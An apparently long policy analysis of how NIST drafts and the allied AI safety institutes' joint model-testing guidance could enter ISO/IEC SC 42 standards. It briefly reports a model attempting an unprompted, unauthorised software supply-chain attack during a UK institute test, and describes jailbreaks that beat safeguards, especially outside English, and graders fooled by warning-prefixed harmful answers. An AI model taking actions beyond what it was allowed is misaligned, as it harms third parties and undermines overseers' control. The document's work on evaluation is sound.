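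During one of the AI Security Institute's tests in 2026, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 attempted an unauthorised attack on a software supply chain, and the institute published an investigation on 23 October. Rules for containing and supervising models will therefore have to cover outside testers as well as developers.

The institute plans to establish best practice with developers, other governments and technical bodies such as its American counterpart. It hopes this work "could later inform formal technical standards", a weaker commitment than NIST's plan to submit a particular text to a particular committee. It also says it does not seek to impose requirements on frontier developers.

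That restraint partly reflects the institute's lack of power. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that it cannot legally compel companies to share their models and depends on their goodwill. They credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released, so the cooperation has been useful. But needing access to models also gives the institute a reason to avoid recommending anything that would lead companies to withdraw it, so a company can weaken a practice without submitting a public comment.

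Parliament could change this balance. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026) listed gaps in British policy, including the lack of statutory access to models, controls on training and internal deployment, mandatory incident reporting and a power to stop dangerous activity. If legislators filled these gaps, regulators could use the institute's best practice to explain what the new duties require. Developers would then have a stronger reason to contest the wording, and the institute would have to write recommendations precise enough for a regulator to enforce.

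### How drafting can go wrong

An institute may recommend a safeguard before researchers know its limits. In October 2026, the UK institute found that removing selected material from training data was an effective safeguard for openly released protein models, but that further training after release (fine-tuning) might undo its effect. A standard that simply required this filtering could give users false confidence. NIST reduces this risk by leaving out unsettled methods, but if it leaves out too much, developers could meet the standard without changing their practices. Drafters can include a promising method more safely if they state the conditions under which researchers have tested it.

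Drafters can also duplicate work that SC 42 has already begun, such as its projects on AI testing and reliability, to which NIST experts contribute. NIST adjusted its two topics to limit the overlap and asked reviewers how the TEVV draft would fit with existing guidance. But SC 42 continues its work while NIST consults. The documentation draft takes its definition of an AI system from ISO/IEC 22989, the international standard on AI terminology, which SC 42 is amending to cover generative AI. NIST staff also take part in that project, so they should learn of changes early, but they may still have to revise the draft to match.

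National assumptions are harder to detect because drafters may share them with most of the people they consult. NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, which runs the zero drafts, aims to "expand U.S. AI dominance". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025), commenting on the documentation outline, called NIST's work on such texts essential to maintaining American leadership in AI. These aims do not prove that the draft favours American companies, but its many optional fields suit the American preference for voluntary, industry-led standards, since each developer decides how much to disclose according to its own objectives. A European regulator who needs comparable information from every developer may want the draft to require more.

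Profiles would partly solve the problem, because the European Union could use one to require more information without reopening the basic template. But a profile cannot remove a required field, so it would not help a government that considers one too strict. NIST could find such objections before submission by asking institutes and companies in several countries to fill in the template for real models. It has already invited organisations to pilot the draft.

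A government can also change an institute's mandate in the middle of a project. In June 2025, the US Commerce Department renamed the American institute CAISI, made it industry's main contact for testing and joint research, and asked it to help industry develop voluntary standards, SSTI reported. CIO Dive reported concerns at the time that proposed budget cuts and staff departures would weaken NIST. The zero drafts continued, perhaps because they belong to a different NIST office.

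In June 2026, President Trump ordered NIST and several other agencies to build a classified benchmarking process within 60 days, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). If the evidence for a practice comes from classified tests, SC 42's members will have to accept it on trust or reject it.

Trump signed the order behind CAISI's second renaming on 29 September 2026. It could affect the wording of the drafts, because it changes the term for AI to "Super Intelligence" in federal documents generally, as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced. *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), an alert from the American law firm Wiley Rein, explains that the order applies only to new documents. The new term includes everything that federal law currently defines as AI, but the president's science adviser must propose a new legal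 definition. The firm warns that federal terminology could diverge from international standards.

NIST published its documentation draft two months before the order and used "AI" throughout. If the final version uses "SI", INCITS/AI will probably have to change the term back for SC 42. Foreign readers could also misunderstand the scope, because researchers normally use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, but the draft also covers simple predictive models. For now, NIST could prevent the confusion with a note that "SI" means the same as "AI" in ISO/IEC 22989. If Congress adopts a different definition, drafters will have to check whether each requirement still covers the same systems.

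## Agreeing the practice across the allied network

Automated benchmark evaluation was the first practice to go from a national draft to a text agreed by the partner governments. The Network discussed the subject in San Diego in December 2025, and NIST published its draft guidance, AI 800-2, the following month. The Network issued a preliminary consensus in February 2026 and completed its own document in July. Before the San Diego discussion, its members had tested models together three times and learned that two institutes can easily get different scores from the same model.

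### Three rounds of joint testing

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), as the Network was then called, planned in its founding mission statement to use joint exercises to build common best practices for testing. It had already finished a pilot.

| Exercise | Participants | Models | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, October to November 2024 | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Llama-3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading comprehension, ability in 14 languages |
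| Languages, presented in February 2025 | All members except the United States | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 (27B) | Safeguards against five kinds of harm in ten languages |
| Agents, published in July 2025 | All members except the United States | Four main models, unnamed | Data leakage and fraud in nine languages; 119 hacking challenges |

In the pilot, three institutes ran the same mathematics test on the same model. Singapore's initial score was 89.9%, compared with 94.8% for the United Kingdom and 96.4% for the United States. The staff shared their code and read the model's answers together. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports that they traced the gap to how their software extracted the final answer and to limits on how long the model could reason. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%. Without the joint review,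 a reader could have mistaken a software problem for a difference between two models.

The reading test also produced different scores, but for another reason. The American team had spent time improving its prompts and recorded a score of 82.7, while Singapore and the United Kingdom used basic instructions and recorded 77.5 and 73.3. All three figures were correct, but the American one was closer to what the model could do with expert help, and the others to what it did with little guidance. A common method has to eliminate errors like the one in the mathematics test, but it can allow different choices about prompting as long as evaluators have to declare them.

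The language exercise tested whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages. Members translated more than 6,000 prompts, Singapore ran the tests on two models, and native speakers and a third model graded the answers. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on average, the human graders found 85.1% of one model's responses acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were slightly weaker in most other languages than in English, and they were weakest against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around them).

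The automated judge's grades differed from the human graders' on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. Often the model gave a warning and then supplied the harmful information, and the judge accepted the answer because of the warning. An institute that relied on this judge alone could therefore overestimate a model's safety, by different amounts in different languages. The human grades were also imperfect, since most languages had few graders and the results came from a single run.

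Agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks, proved harder to grade. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 tasks per language in which an agent might commit fraud or leak sensitive information. The larger model behaved safely in about 46% of tasks on average and the smaller one in about 23%. Two other models served as judges. One disagreed with the human graders in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23% to 41%. People also disagreed among themselves about what counted as safe, for instance whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without first removing the patient's name.

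The UK institute, the EU's AI Office and Australia gave two openly released models ten attempts at each hacking challenge. They varied the settings one at a time, including temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. One model's success rate fell at high temperatures, but the other's barely changed, probably because its other settings already limited the randomness. Setting the same temperature for every model therefore does not guarantee equal conditions.

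Errors in the test setup caused some of the failures. In one task, the instructions named a file "encrypt.txt" when it was called "encrypt.py", and Seah and colleagues attribute four failures in ten attempts to this mistake. A keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. The models could still have solved these tasks another way, so the percentages do not show how many failures the faults caused. But an institute that fixed its environment would probably report higher capabilities for the same model than an institute that did not.

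A common method would therefore have to standardise how evaluators extract answers, apply grading criteria, translate tasks and check that each task can be solved. It could let evaluators choose their own prompts, temperature and computing budgets, provided they report them. The exercises give less evidence on whether institutes working separately would get matching results with such a method, because Singapore ran most of the tests in the language exercise and in the fraud and leakage part of the agent exercise.

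### From NIST's draft to the Network's text

CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting, where members also heard from industry and technical organisations. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight areas of agreement from the meeting. Members agreed, for example, that evaluators should state their objectives beforehand and describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work. NIST said that the consensus reflected many of its own efforts, including AI 800-2. But the public comment period on AI 800-2 ran until 31 March, so the partners settled the main principles before NIST had heard from everyone who wanted to comment.

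The July document, *Best Practice* by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, openly builds on the American draft. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* sets out the scope and structure of that draft.

| Subject | NIST draft, January 2026 | Network document, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main readers | Technical staff at developers, deployers and outside evaluators | Outside evaluators |
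| Setting objectives and choosing benchmarks | Included | Included |
| Running the evaluation | Included | Included, with more specific advice on drawing out a model's abilities |
| AI agents | Included | Mostly excluded |
| Analysing and reporting results | A separate section | Advice on records and uncertainty, but none on interpretation |

The Network kept NIST's sequence of steps and its three principles for designing a test: comparability, similarity to real use and control of costs. It renamed NIST's "performance optimisation" as "capability elicitation" and expanded the advice on it, using a protocol from the UK institute. It also drew on Singapore's guide to testing AI applications and recommended British and Singaporean evaluation software. A note on European rules says that the EU's code of practice requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible, which gives developers that have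 signed the code a practical reason to read the document.

In February, members agreed that evaluations should consider different languages and cultures, and that non-specialists should be able to understand the main findings. The July text gives no instructions on either. The omission of languages is surprising after two exercises on the subject, and it matters for uptake because countries outside the Network need to know whether a safeguard works in their own languages.

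The February text also left five questions open. Individual members later published their views on four of them: France on priorities when resources are short, Singapore on testing whole systems, Canada on what to disclose, and the EU's AI Office on the risks an evaluation should address. These posts are not agreed Network guidance. Participants had not reached consensus on the fifth question, how flexible report templates should be.

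The Network refers readers to the initial public draft of AI 800-2 for many details. If NIST changes that draft, the Network will have to check whether its own advice still fits. A standards committee would need these details in the text or in a stable document it could cite.

NIST said when it announced the February consensus that CAISI takes part in the Network partly to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". The July text contains nothing like this, and its technical advice would be as useful in China as in Canada. Chinese delegates at SC 42 may still judge the text by the stated aims of its main contributor.

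### Following the document through one evaluation

Suppose an energy regulator worries that a new language model could help attackers find weaknesses in software that controls power stations, so it hires an outside firm to examine the model. The figures below are invented, but the procedure is the Network's.

The firm first writes down its objective, which is to find out whether the model is better at this work than its predecessor and needs fuller testing. It then defines the measurement construct, the exact ability it wants to measure. It chooses the ability to find and explain a security flaw in up to 200 lines of code, without tools, because "hacking skill" is too vague. It measures finding and explaining separately, because a model might guess the right line without understanding the flaw. It also records what the construct leaves out, such as using the flaw to break into a system.

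Next, the firm surveys public benchmarks. It rejects one on which the older model already scores 97%, because the new model has almost no room to do better. It chooses another with 500 questions and a published score for human programmers. Its staff read a sample of the questions and check whether the full set has been online long enough for the model to have seen it in training.

Under the protocol, the firm will grade both models by the same criteria, because otherwise the scores would reflect differences in grading. The prompts can differ, because the firm wants each model's best performance and a prompt that suits one may work poorly for the other. The firm will allow three attempts per item to control costs.

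To elicit that best performance, the firm divides the 500 items into separate sets. It uses 5 to see how the models behave, 375 to try out prompts and settings, and the last 120 only for the final score. After several recorded changes, the new model's score on the 375 rises from 52% to 66%. The model scores 61% on the unseen 120, and the firm reports that figure because some of the improvement on the larger set may come from prompts that happen to suit those questions.

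This division follows the Network's rule of thumb of 70% to 80% of items for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final score, but it leaves a wide margin of error. With 120 items, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 52% to 70%, so the firm could not confidently say that the new model beats a predecessor that scored 55%, even if it does. Using 300 items for the final score would narrow the interval to about 55% to 67%. The Network's document allows this because it gives the percentages only as a starting point and recommends calculating how many items a test needs.

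A program can check whether the model named the correct line, but the firm uses a second model to grade the explanations. The firm's staff grade 60 explanations by hand and find that the second model accepts vague ones, so they tighten the criteria and check again. They do this before the final run, since changing the criteria afterwards could favour one of the models being tested.

Debugging starts with small trial runs and continues throughout. The staff read the transcripts and find that the model's safeguards caused it to refuse some questions, which lowers the score without showing a lack of ability. Two other items include a code comment that gives away the answer. The firm also compares its early scores with the developer's published ones, because a hosting company may be running a weaker version of the model. If the model's output includes a remark that it seems to be taking a test,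 the firm reports that too, since the model may behave differently in real use.

The regulator receives a score, a margin of error and a full record of how the firm obtained them. But it still has to decide what a score of 61% means for the safety of power stations, because the Network left the interpretation of results out of scope.

### What the document leaves out

The Network also excluded several kinds of test that matter more to frontier safety than question-and-answer benchmarks do:

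- red-teaming of a model's safeguards;
- agent evaluations, which test whether a model can use tools and complete long tasks;
- expert assessments of whether a model can do specialised work at a professional level;
- propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way;
- human uplift studies;
- open-world evaluations, an emerging field;
- the design of new evaluations, as opposed to the use of existing ones.

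The energy regulator would need several of these. Its consultants found out whether the model can spot a flaw in a short piece of code. They did not find out whether an attacker could get past the safeguards, whether the model could carry out an intrusion by itself, or how much it would help someone with little training. A set of exam questions would not have revealed the unauthorised attack that Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted, without being asked, while acting as an agent in a UK test.

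Evaluators can still use a benchmark to screen for models that need closer study. The Network recommends combining benchmarks with other methods, and says it began with automated evaluations because new evaluators are likely to run them first. Automated evaluations are also the easiest to agree on. Seah and colleagues found that testing agents often meant redesigning the tasks, tools and grading instructions, and the members had not settled those problems when they wrote the document. NIST was also still receiving evidence, including recent findings on the reliability of agents that Princeton University researchers submitted in *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026).

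UK AISI announced after the July meeting in Seoul that the Network will work on agents next. The members took seven months after the San Diego meeting to finish their only completed document. At that pace, guidance on agents would appear in early 2027, though the subject is harder and could easily take longer. Until then, a government that submitted the completed document to ISO/IEC would standardise a useful part of model testing but few of the tests on which decisions about dangerous models depend.

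### What the partners can share with a standards body

An agreed method spreads only if its developers can publish it, but parts of frontier testing are unsafe to publish. The Canadian AI Safety Institute addressed this problem in its post for the Network. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada recommends that evaluators be open by default and disclose the purpose of a test, the method, the exact model and settings, the uncertainty in the results and any conflicts of interest. It makes exceptions for three kinds of material.

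The most obvious exception is test questions that contain dangerous knowledge, since a good test of whether a model can explain how to make a weapon may itself contain the explanation. Evaluators should also withhold successful ways of getting around a model's safeguards. They should withhold harmless test questions too, because if these become public, developers may train later models on them, by accident or on purpose, and high scores will no longer prove much.

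The institute would give the public enough to understand the result, let trusted bodies such as the Network's members see sensitive material under controls, and give the developer details of the vulnerabilities it has to fix. For a secret test set, an evaluator could publicly describe how experts wrote and checked the questions, perhaps with a few artificial examples.

SC 42 does not belong in the trusted group, because its members include countries outside the Network and some of its experts work for firms whose models the tests are meant to assess. The partners could therefore submit the general procedure for an evaluation, but not their most sensitive tests or the evidence from them. Even harmless questions are poorly suited to a published standard, because publication would make them less useful as tests.

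Because of this limit, a country outside the Network could follow the standard and still have to take on trust a member's claim that a model is dangerous. The Canadian institute suggests that impartial third parties, including Network members, keep the private test sets. That would protect the tests but give members a lasting advantage over other users of the standard. Members could reduce objections to this arrangement by letting vetted experts from other countries inspect the questions without taking copies, or by helping those countries build comparable tests of their own.

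### The UK-Canada agreement

Some partners are also working on standards in pairs. On 13 October 2026, the United Kingdom and Canada renewed their 2024 partnership on AI security. According to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), they will work on "interoperable standards" so that appropriate security practices are recognised and widely adopted, and will identify priorities for cooperation on common international standards.

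Two countries could keep separate standards and still make them interoperable by requiring compatible evidence, so that a company tested in London would not have to start again in Ottawa. Two governments can probably arrange this faster than ten. But if other pairs make their own arrangements, the Network could end up with several pairs of compatible standards and no common text. Someone would then have to reconcile those standards before approaching ISO/IEC.

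The agreement also covers regular exchanges on evaluation methods, possible staff exchanges and coordinated tests. The two governments will share sensitive reports through the channels of the Five Eyes, their intelligence partnership with Australia, New Zealand and the United States. This is selective disclosure within a smaller group than the Network, most of whose members are not in the Five Eyes. The announcement does not name a practice to standardise, a deadline or a standards body, so for now the agreement commits the two countries to cooperation but not to the two-step route.

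### No formal route into SC 42

There is no evidence that the Network has a formal route into SC 42. The subcommittee has more than 80 liaisons, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1, but nothing indicates that the Network is one of them. There is also no sign that a member's national body has submitted the July document or plans to. The Network's 2024 mission statement covers research, testing, guidance and inclusion, but does not mention ISO or IEC.

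The informal links are better. NIST belongs to the Network through CAISI and sends experts to SC 42. As an SC 42 liaison, the European Commission could raise the document in discussion. The Network's nine member countries also have national bodies, and if their institutes persuaded those bodies to support a proposal, it would have backing from five continents.

At present, the Network's advice is most likely to reach SC 42 through NIST's zero draft on testing and evaluation, which NIST already intends to send to the American committee for SC 42. NIST could add the Network's advice on elicitation or grading to that draft without waiting for the Network to gain formal status. But the text would reach SC 42 as an American proposal, and delegates would not know which parts the other governments had already accepted. NIST could show them by marking the passages that come from the Network's document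 and inviting the partners' national bodies to co-sponsor the proposal.

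## Taking the text through ISO/IEC, and how long it takes

Anyone who brings an allied text to SC 42 must now follow new rules. Until October 2026, the subcommittee used a general rulebook and a supplement for JTC 1, and finished documents could take one of two shortcuts: the fast track, or a separate procedure for Publicly Available Specifications. On 5 October, the date announced in ISO/IEC JTC 1's *2026 Q2 Newsletter* (2026), a single edition of the ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1, replaced the rulebook and its supplements. One "adoption process" now replaces both shortcuts, according to an ISO circular by Rossi (2026), *Upcoming Publication of a Single Aligned Edition of the ISO/IEC Directives*. Older arguments about whether the fast track is fast enough are therefore out of date. The separate 18-, 24- and 36-month tracks have also gone, and every approved project now has 36 months to reach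 its final vote.

### Who can submit a text, and by which route

The new Directives (ISO/IEC, 2026) allow a national body to propose a new standard to SC 42. Several bodies inside ISO and IEC can also do so, as can outside organisations with category A liaison status. A national institute cannot propose a standard in its own name.

The Network would probably have to change before it could qualify as a category A liaison. It would need to be a legal entity with statutes, have a formal process for reaching consensus, and be open to members worldwide or across a broad region, whereas it now chooses its members by invitation. Category B, reserved for intergovernmental organisations, carries no right to propose work. For now, it is simplest for one member's national body to submit the text, since a single proposer is enough.

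| Route | Who can start it | Votes needed | Voting and comment periods by default | How far others can change the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New International Standard | National body, category A liaison, some ISO/IEC bodies | Two-thirds to start; two-thirds in favour and no more than a quarter against to approve | 38 weeks | Completely, until the enquiry vote |
| Contribution to an existing project | Experts named by national bodies and liaisons | None of its own | Whatever remains of the project | Completely |
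| Adoption of a published document | Participating member, secretariat, category A liaison or Recognized Submitter | Two-thirds to start; then as for a new standard | 16 weeks | Not at all, unless it moves to the ordinary process |
| Technical Specification | As for a new standard | Two-thirds to start, two-thirds to publish | 20 weeks | Completely, until the final vote |
| Publicly Available Specification, from an existing document | The committee's chair | Simple majority | 8 weeks | Only small edits without a new vote |
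| International Workshop Agreement | Anyone, if ISO's or IEC's management board agrees | No national vote | 90 days' notice | Workshop participants decide |

These periods leave out the time that experts spend drafting and answering comments, which usually takes up most of a project.

### The ordinary process

A proposer has to nominate a project leader, explain how the work fits the committee's business plan and supply at least an outline. National bodies then have 12 weeks to vote, or 8 if the chair shortens the ballot. Two-thirds of the participating members that vote must approve. In a committee as large as SC 42, at least five of those in favour must also promise experts. The Network could easily find five countries willing to send experts, but its members are too few to supply two-thirds of the votes.

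After approval, a working group revises the text until its experts agree. The whole committee then has at least eight weeks to comment. Next, all national bodies have 12 weeks to vote on an enquiry draft. If they ask for technical changes, they normally have another six weeks to vote on the corrected text. Nobody can make technical changes during that vote.

A well-prepared draft can skip some of these steps. The chair may omit the committee's comment stage if the experts have already reached consensus, and a text that passes the enquiry vote without technical changes goes directly to publication. If the first ballot is also shortened, the voting periods total 20 weeks. Before the enquiry vote, the chair also decides whether there is consensus, and a country that keeps objecting has a right to be heard but no veto.

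ISO and IEC automatically cancel a project that has not reached the enquiry stage within 30 months or its final vote within 36. A project for an International Standard can be extended once, by up to 12 months. Time that laboratories spend testing a method against each other does not count toward these limits, which could help work on model evaluation. The institutes could repeat exercises like their joint tests inside an SC 42 project without risking cancellation, but users would wait longer for the standard.

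NIST has chosen the ordinary process for its zero drafts, which means they could be completely rewritten. Sponsors who want to influence someone else's project can instead nominate experts to that project's working group. Those experts can propose text at any time, but a large change of scope needs a two-thirds vote.

### Adopting a finished document

The adoption process gives sponsors much more protection. A participating member can propose a document that any outside organisation has published, if that organisation consents. The committee then has four weeks to vote on whether to begin. If two-thirds agree and the chair confirms the decision, the text goes to the same 12-week enquiry vote as any other draft.

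National bodies can comment during that vote, but they cannot amend the text within the adoption process. If the comments can wait, the document goes to publication and the committee keeps the comments for a later revision. If the text needs immediate changes, the adoption ends. The document can then move into the ordinary process, unless the organisation that wrote it has ruled this out in advance.

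BSI or ANSI could therefore propose the Network's July 2026 guidance as it stands. The sponsors would not have to rewrite it in ISO's usual format, because most of the drafting rules are only recommendations for adopted texts. But the guidance relies on NIST's unfinished AI 800-2, which alone could prompt a comment requiring immediate changes. The document must also fill a gap in the committee's programme, but SC 42 is already writing a specification on testing generative AI. Countries outside the Network might also resent having to accept or reject the text as a whole, because the ordinary process would let them change it.

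A consortium that expects to submit several documents can apply to become a Recognized Submitter. The committee decides in an eight-week ballot, again by a two-thirds majority. The status lasts two years at first, and the consortium normally has to submit its first document within six months.

### Quicker kinds of document

Sponsors can get an ISO/IEC document sooner if they accept something less than an International Standard, such as a Technical Specification, which suits a subject that is still developing. A Technical Specification can contain requirements, and the committee can later convert it into an International Standard by a two-thirds vote.

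ISO and IEC still have a type of document called a Publicly Available Specification, separate from the old JTC 1 shortcut that used the term in its name. If the need is urgent, the chair can put an existing outside document to an eight-week vote, decided by simple majority. In principle, the Network's guidance could pass this way in a few months. The specification could last at most six years, after which the committee must convert it to another type of document or withdraw it. ISO and IEC also allow competing specifications on the same subject, so another country could publish a different method, and neither would be the settled international one.

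An International Workshop Agreement does not require a national vote. Any organisation can register for the workshop without being appointed by its national body. The chair judges when participants agree, and ISO then publishes the text unless someone appeals within eight weeks. American and Chinese developers could use a workshop to agree on a first incident-report form while their governments negotiated. The agreement would carry less authority than a standard because the participants speak only for themselves.

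### One ballot under three sets of rules

Suppose SC 42 still has the 45 participating members it had in 2025, and they vote on an allied text about model evaluation. Nine abstain, 26 vote in favour and 10 vote against. Abstentions do not count, so 72% of the votes are in favour.

The text passes as a Publicly Available Specification, which needs 19 of the 36 votes, and as a Technical Specification, which needs 24. As an International Standard, it gets the required two-thirds majority but fails the enquiry vote, because 10 of the 36 votes (27.8%) are negative and the limit is a quarter of all votes.

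When only participating members vote, the limit on negative votes is always the harder condition to meet, because it requires at least 75% of votes to be in favour. The sponsors would need 27 votes. If all nine Network countries took part and voted in favour, they would still have to persuade 18 others. Any ten countries could block the text.

Every national body may vote at the enquiry stage, including those that do not participate in SC 42, and their votes can change the result. If five non-participating bodies supported the text, it would pass with 10 negative votes out of 41, or 24.4%. The Network therefore has a reason to consult smaller countries early, even those that have never sent an expert to SC 42.

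A country that votes against an enquiry draft must submit technical comments, or its vote does not count. If two of the ten opponents gave only political reasons, the committee would count 8 negative votes out of 34, or 23.5%, and the text would pass without outside help. This rule makes it harder to reject a document merely because of who sponsored it, but a determined opponent can usually find something technical to criticise, particularly in a field as unsettled as model evaluation.

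### Where frontier work could enter SC 42's programme

Much of the frontier material that the institutes might submit overlaps with projects that SC 42 has already begun.

| Project | Subject | Latest known status | What the institutes could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42119-2 | Overview of AI testing | Published in November 2025 | Changes at the next revision |
| 42119-7 | Red-teaming | In drafting, August 2026 | Ways to plan and report attacks on a model's safeguards |
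| 42119-8 | Testing generative AI that answers text prompts | Working draft, June 2026 | The Network's advice on elicitation and automated grading |
| 25568 | Risks in generative AI | Committee draft, May 2026 | Misuse risks and the safeguards against them |
| 25870 | Data format for reporting AI incidents | Under development, stage not public | Fields for severity, safeguards and the model's autonomy |

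The 42119 series adapts established software testing methods to AI. The final vote on ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025) ran from 9 June to 4 August 2025, and the document was published three months later. MLCommons describes another part, 42119-3, as covering verification and validation, including formal methods and simulation.

Part 7 is a guide to red-teaming any kind of AI system. Its ISO/IEC-approved scope includes how to identify risks, choose objectives and plan an attack. The project began in April 2025 and was still at the drafting stage sixteen months later, according to *Artificial intelligence*, the project page of DIN, the German national body. An expert from an institute can therefore still influence most of the text.

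Singapore proposed Part 8, as Smart Cities World's *Singapore puts forward standard for testing genAI systems* reported. Part 8 covers benchmarks and red-teaming for systems that generate text, and ISO lists safety among the qualities to be assessed. A working draft existed before the Network finished its own benchmark guidance. Singapore has therefore taken part of the Network's subject directly to SC 42 while helping to develop it with partners, and its experts can carry lessons between the two groups.

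China's national body, SAC, proposed 25568. Its *New Work Item Proposal* (2024) named an Alibaba employee as project leader and included several concerns familiar from frontier safety. It warned that generative AI could help malicious people without specialist training, for example by providing malware or knowledge about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It also proposed to set out which companies and users are responsible for controlling each risk. NIST contributes to the project, so American and Chinese experts are already working on one text about these dangers. The document will give guidance on managing risks, but its scope does not mention a threshold at which a developer must stop.

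The American agency NIST supplies the editor of 25870, the project on incident reporting. This gives NIST influence over the drafting, although the Directives tell editors to follow their group's instructions and set aside national positions. NIST's list of projects does not include the stage 25870 has reached.

The other four projects are Technical Specifications, which can be published with less support than an International Standard needs. They will need another vote, and probably more revision, to become International Standards.

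### When incubation saves time

Three durations determine whether developing a text among allies saves time:

- A is the incubation time, from the start of an institute's work to a mature draft.
- S is the time SC 42 needs to produce a standard from a blank page.
- T is the time it needs to turn the mature draft into a standard.

The two-step route takes A + T months and the direct route takes S. The two-step route therefore produces an International Standard sooner only if A + T is less than S. It produces usable guidance sooner whenever A is less than S, because developers can use the institute's text without waiting for the committee.

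The 16 months that NIST took to reach a first draft on documentation are a minimum for A.

There are two useful cases for S. ISO/IEC 42001 took 50 months from the first recorded work to publication. The other case, 25568, is unfinished but easier to follow:

| Step | Date | Months since draft proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Draft proposal | April 2024 | 0 |
| Ballot on starting the project | October 2024 | 7 |
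| Project begins | February 2025 | 10 |
| Committee draft | May 2026 | 25 |
| Publication, as first planned | January 2027 | 33 |
| Publication, if the delay persists | October 2027 | 42 |

The ballot date comes from a catalogue entry for ISO/IEC's proposal, the project's start date from DIN's *Information technology*, and the committee draft's date from the listing for ISO/IEC's draft text. SAC had planned to circulate the committee draft in August 2025, more than eight months before the listed date. The 42-month estimate assumes that the remaining steps take as long as SAC originally expected. It may be too low for an International Standard, which has to pass an enquiry vote that a Technical Specification does not need.

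T is harder to estimate because no zero draft has yet gone through SC 42. Under the adoption process, the voting periods plus up to six weeks for publication total about five months. ISO/IEC 23894 on AI risk management is a rough guide for a text that needs moderate changes. AI Standards Hub's *Information technology* appears to date that standard's draft to January 2022 and its publication to February 2023. Adding three months for an initial ballot gives 15 months. The two longer values below are assumptions for the case where the committee disagrees with much of the draft.

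| What SC 42 does with the draft | T | A + T, if A is 16 | Compared with 25568 (S = 42) | Compared with 42001 (S = 50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopts it unchanged | 5 | 21 | 21 months sooner | 29 months sooner |
| Makes moderate changes | 15 | 31 | 11 months sooner | 19 months sooner |
| Rewrites large parts | 24 | 40 | 2 months sooner | 10 months sooner |
| Reopens almost everything | 36 | 52 | 10 months later | 2 months later |

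If incubation (A) takes 16 months, the two-step route is faster as long as the committee needs less than 26 months in the first comparison or 34 in the second. That margin is comfortable, but 16 months is an optimistic figure for A. If NIST submitted its documentation draft in December 2026, A would already be 21 months. If the Network then spent another seven months agreeing the text, as it did with its benchmark guidance after the San Diego meeting, A would be 28 months. Moderate changes in SC 42 would bring the total to 43 months, one month longer than the estimate for 25568.

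The new deadline also weakens the case for incubation. An ordinary project now has about three months for its initial ballot and 36 months to reach its final vote. That vote and publication take another three to six months. S, counted from the first ballot, should therefore seldom exceed 45 months without an extension. Projects such as ISO/IEC 42001, which had a long preparatory study, could still take longer overall.

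Both comparisons leave out failure. ISO and IEC will cancel some projects that start without a draft, and the members of SC 42 could also reject a mature draft. If they did, the sponsors would still have their guidance but would have spent the incubation time without getting a standard.

For subjects that SC 42 has already taken up, joining the existing project is likely to be faster than starting a new text. If 25568 is published in October 2027, experts who contribute to it now will see the result in less than a year. An institute that began a new text on the same risks in December 2026 and worked at NIST's pace would not have a first draft until April 2028. Allied institutes would do better to develop practice on subjects that SC 42 has not begun, such as tests of whether an agent can carry out a long attack by itself, and to send experts to SC 42's existing projects.

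The time advantage is much more certain for guidance. NIST's first draft came out after 16 months, 26 months sooner than the estimate for 25568 and 34 months sooner than 42001. A company can already try the templates to improve its documentation this year, even if SC 42 later spends three years on the text.

### How quickly the tests go out of date

A method can become obsolete while a committee is still voting on it. The UK's AI Security Institute measures models' hacking ability with cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. In April 2026 a model beat the institute's small, weakly defended test network for the first time. On 1 December the institute reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had solved its hardest range in every completed run.

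Those two events were about eight months apart. If SC 42 had opened a ballot in April on a standard built around the small network, the default voting and comment periods alone would have lasted into January 2027. By then, a high score on that network would no longer have distinguished the strongest models from each other. Even the fastest case in the timetable takes 21 months from launch to an adopted standard, more than twice the time between the first success on the small network and the defeat of the hardest one in the institute's tests.

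Models' hacking ability has improved unusually fast, so tests of other abilities may stay useful for longer. Controlled trials of how much a model helps a novice, for example, compare two groups of people and have no fixed top score. But a committee cannot know in advance which tests will stay useful, and it can expect a first edition to remain unchanged for up to five years.

Reporting rules should last longer than the tests, which is a reason to leave the tests out of the standard. In the December result, the models ran with their safeguards off and faced no active defenders, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. Readers need these facts to interpret a success on any range, easy or hard, so SC 42 could require evaluators to report them. It could also require evaluators to say when a test has become too easy to distinguish the best models.

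## What NIST's risk framework contributed to ISO/IEC 23894 and 42001

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) is the obvious precedent for turning American guidance into ISO/IEC standards, but the order of publication does not prove that ISO/IEC 23894 and 42001 drew on it. NIST published the framework in January 2023 and encourages international standards to incorporate it. Within eleven months, ISO and IEC had published ISO/IEC 23894 on AI risk and ISO/IEC 42001 on managing AI in an organisation, but SC 42 was already working on both before NIST finished.

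It is reasonable to conclude that SC 42 took a concept from the AI RMF if four conditions hold:

1. NIST published the concept before SC 42 settled its own text.
2. The two texts could not both have taken it from an older source.
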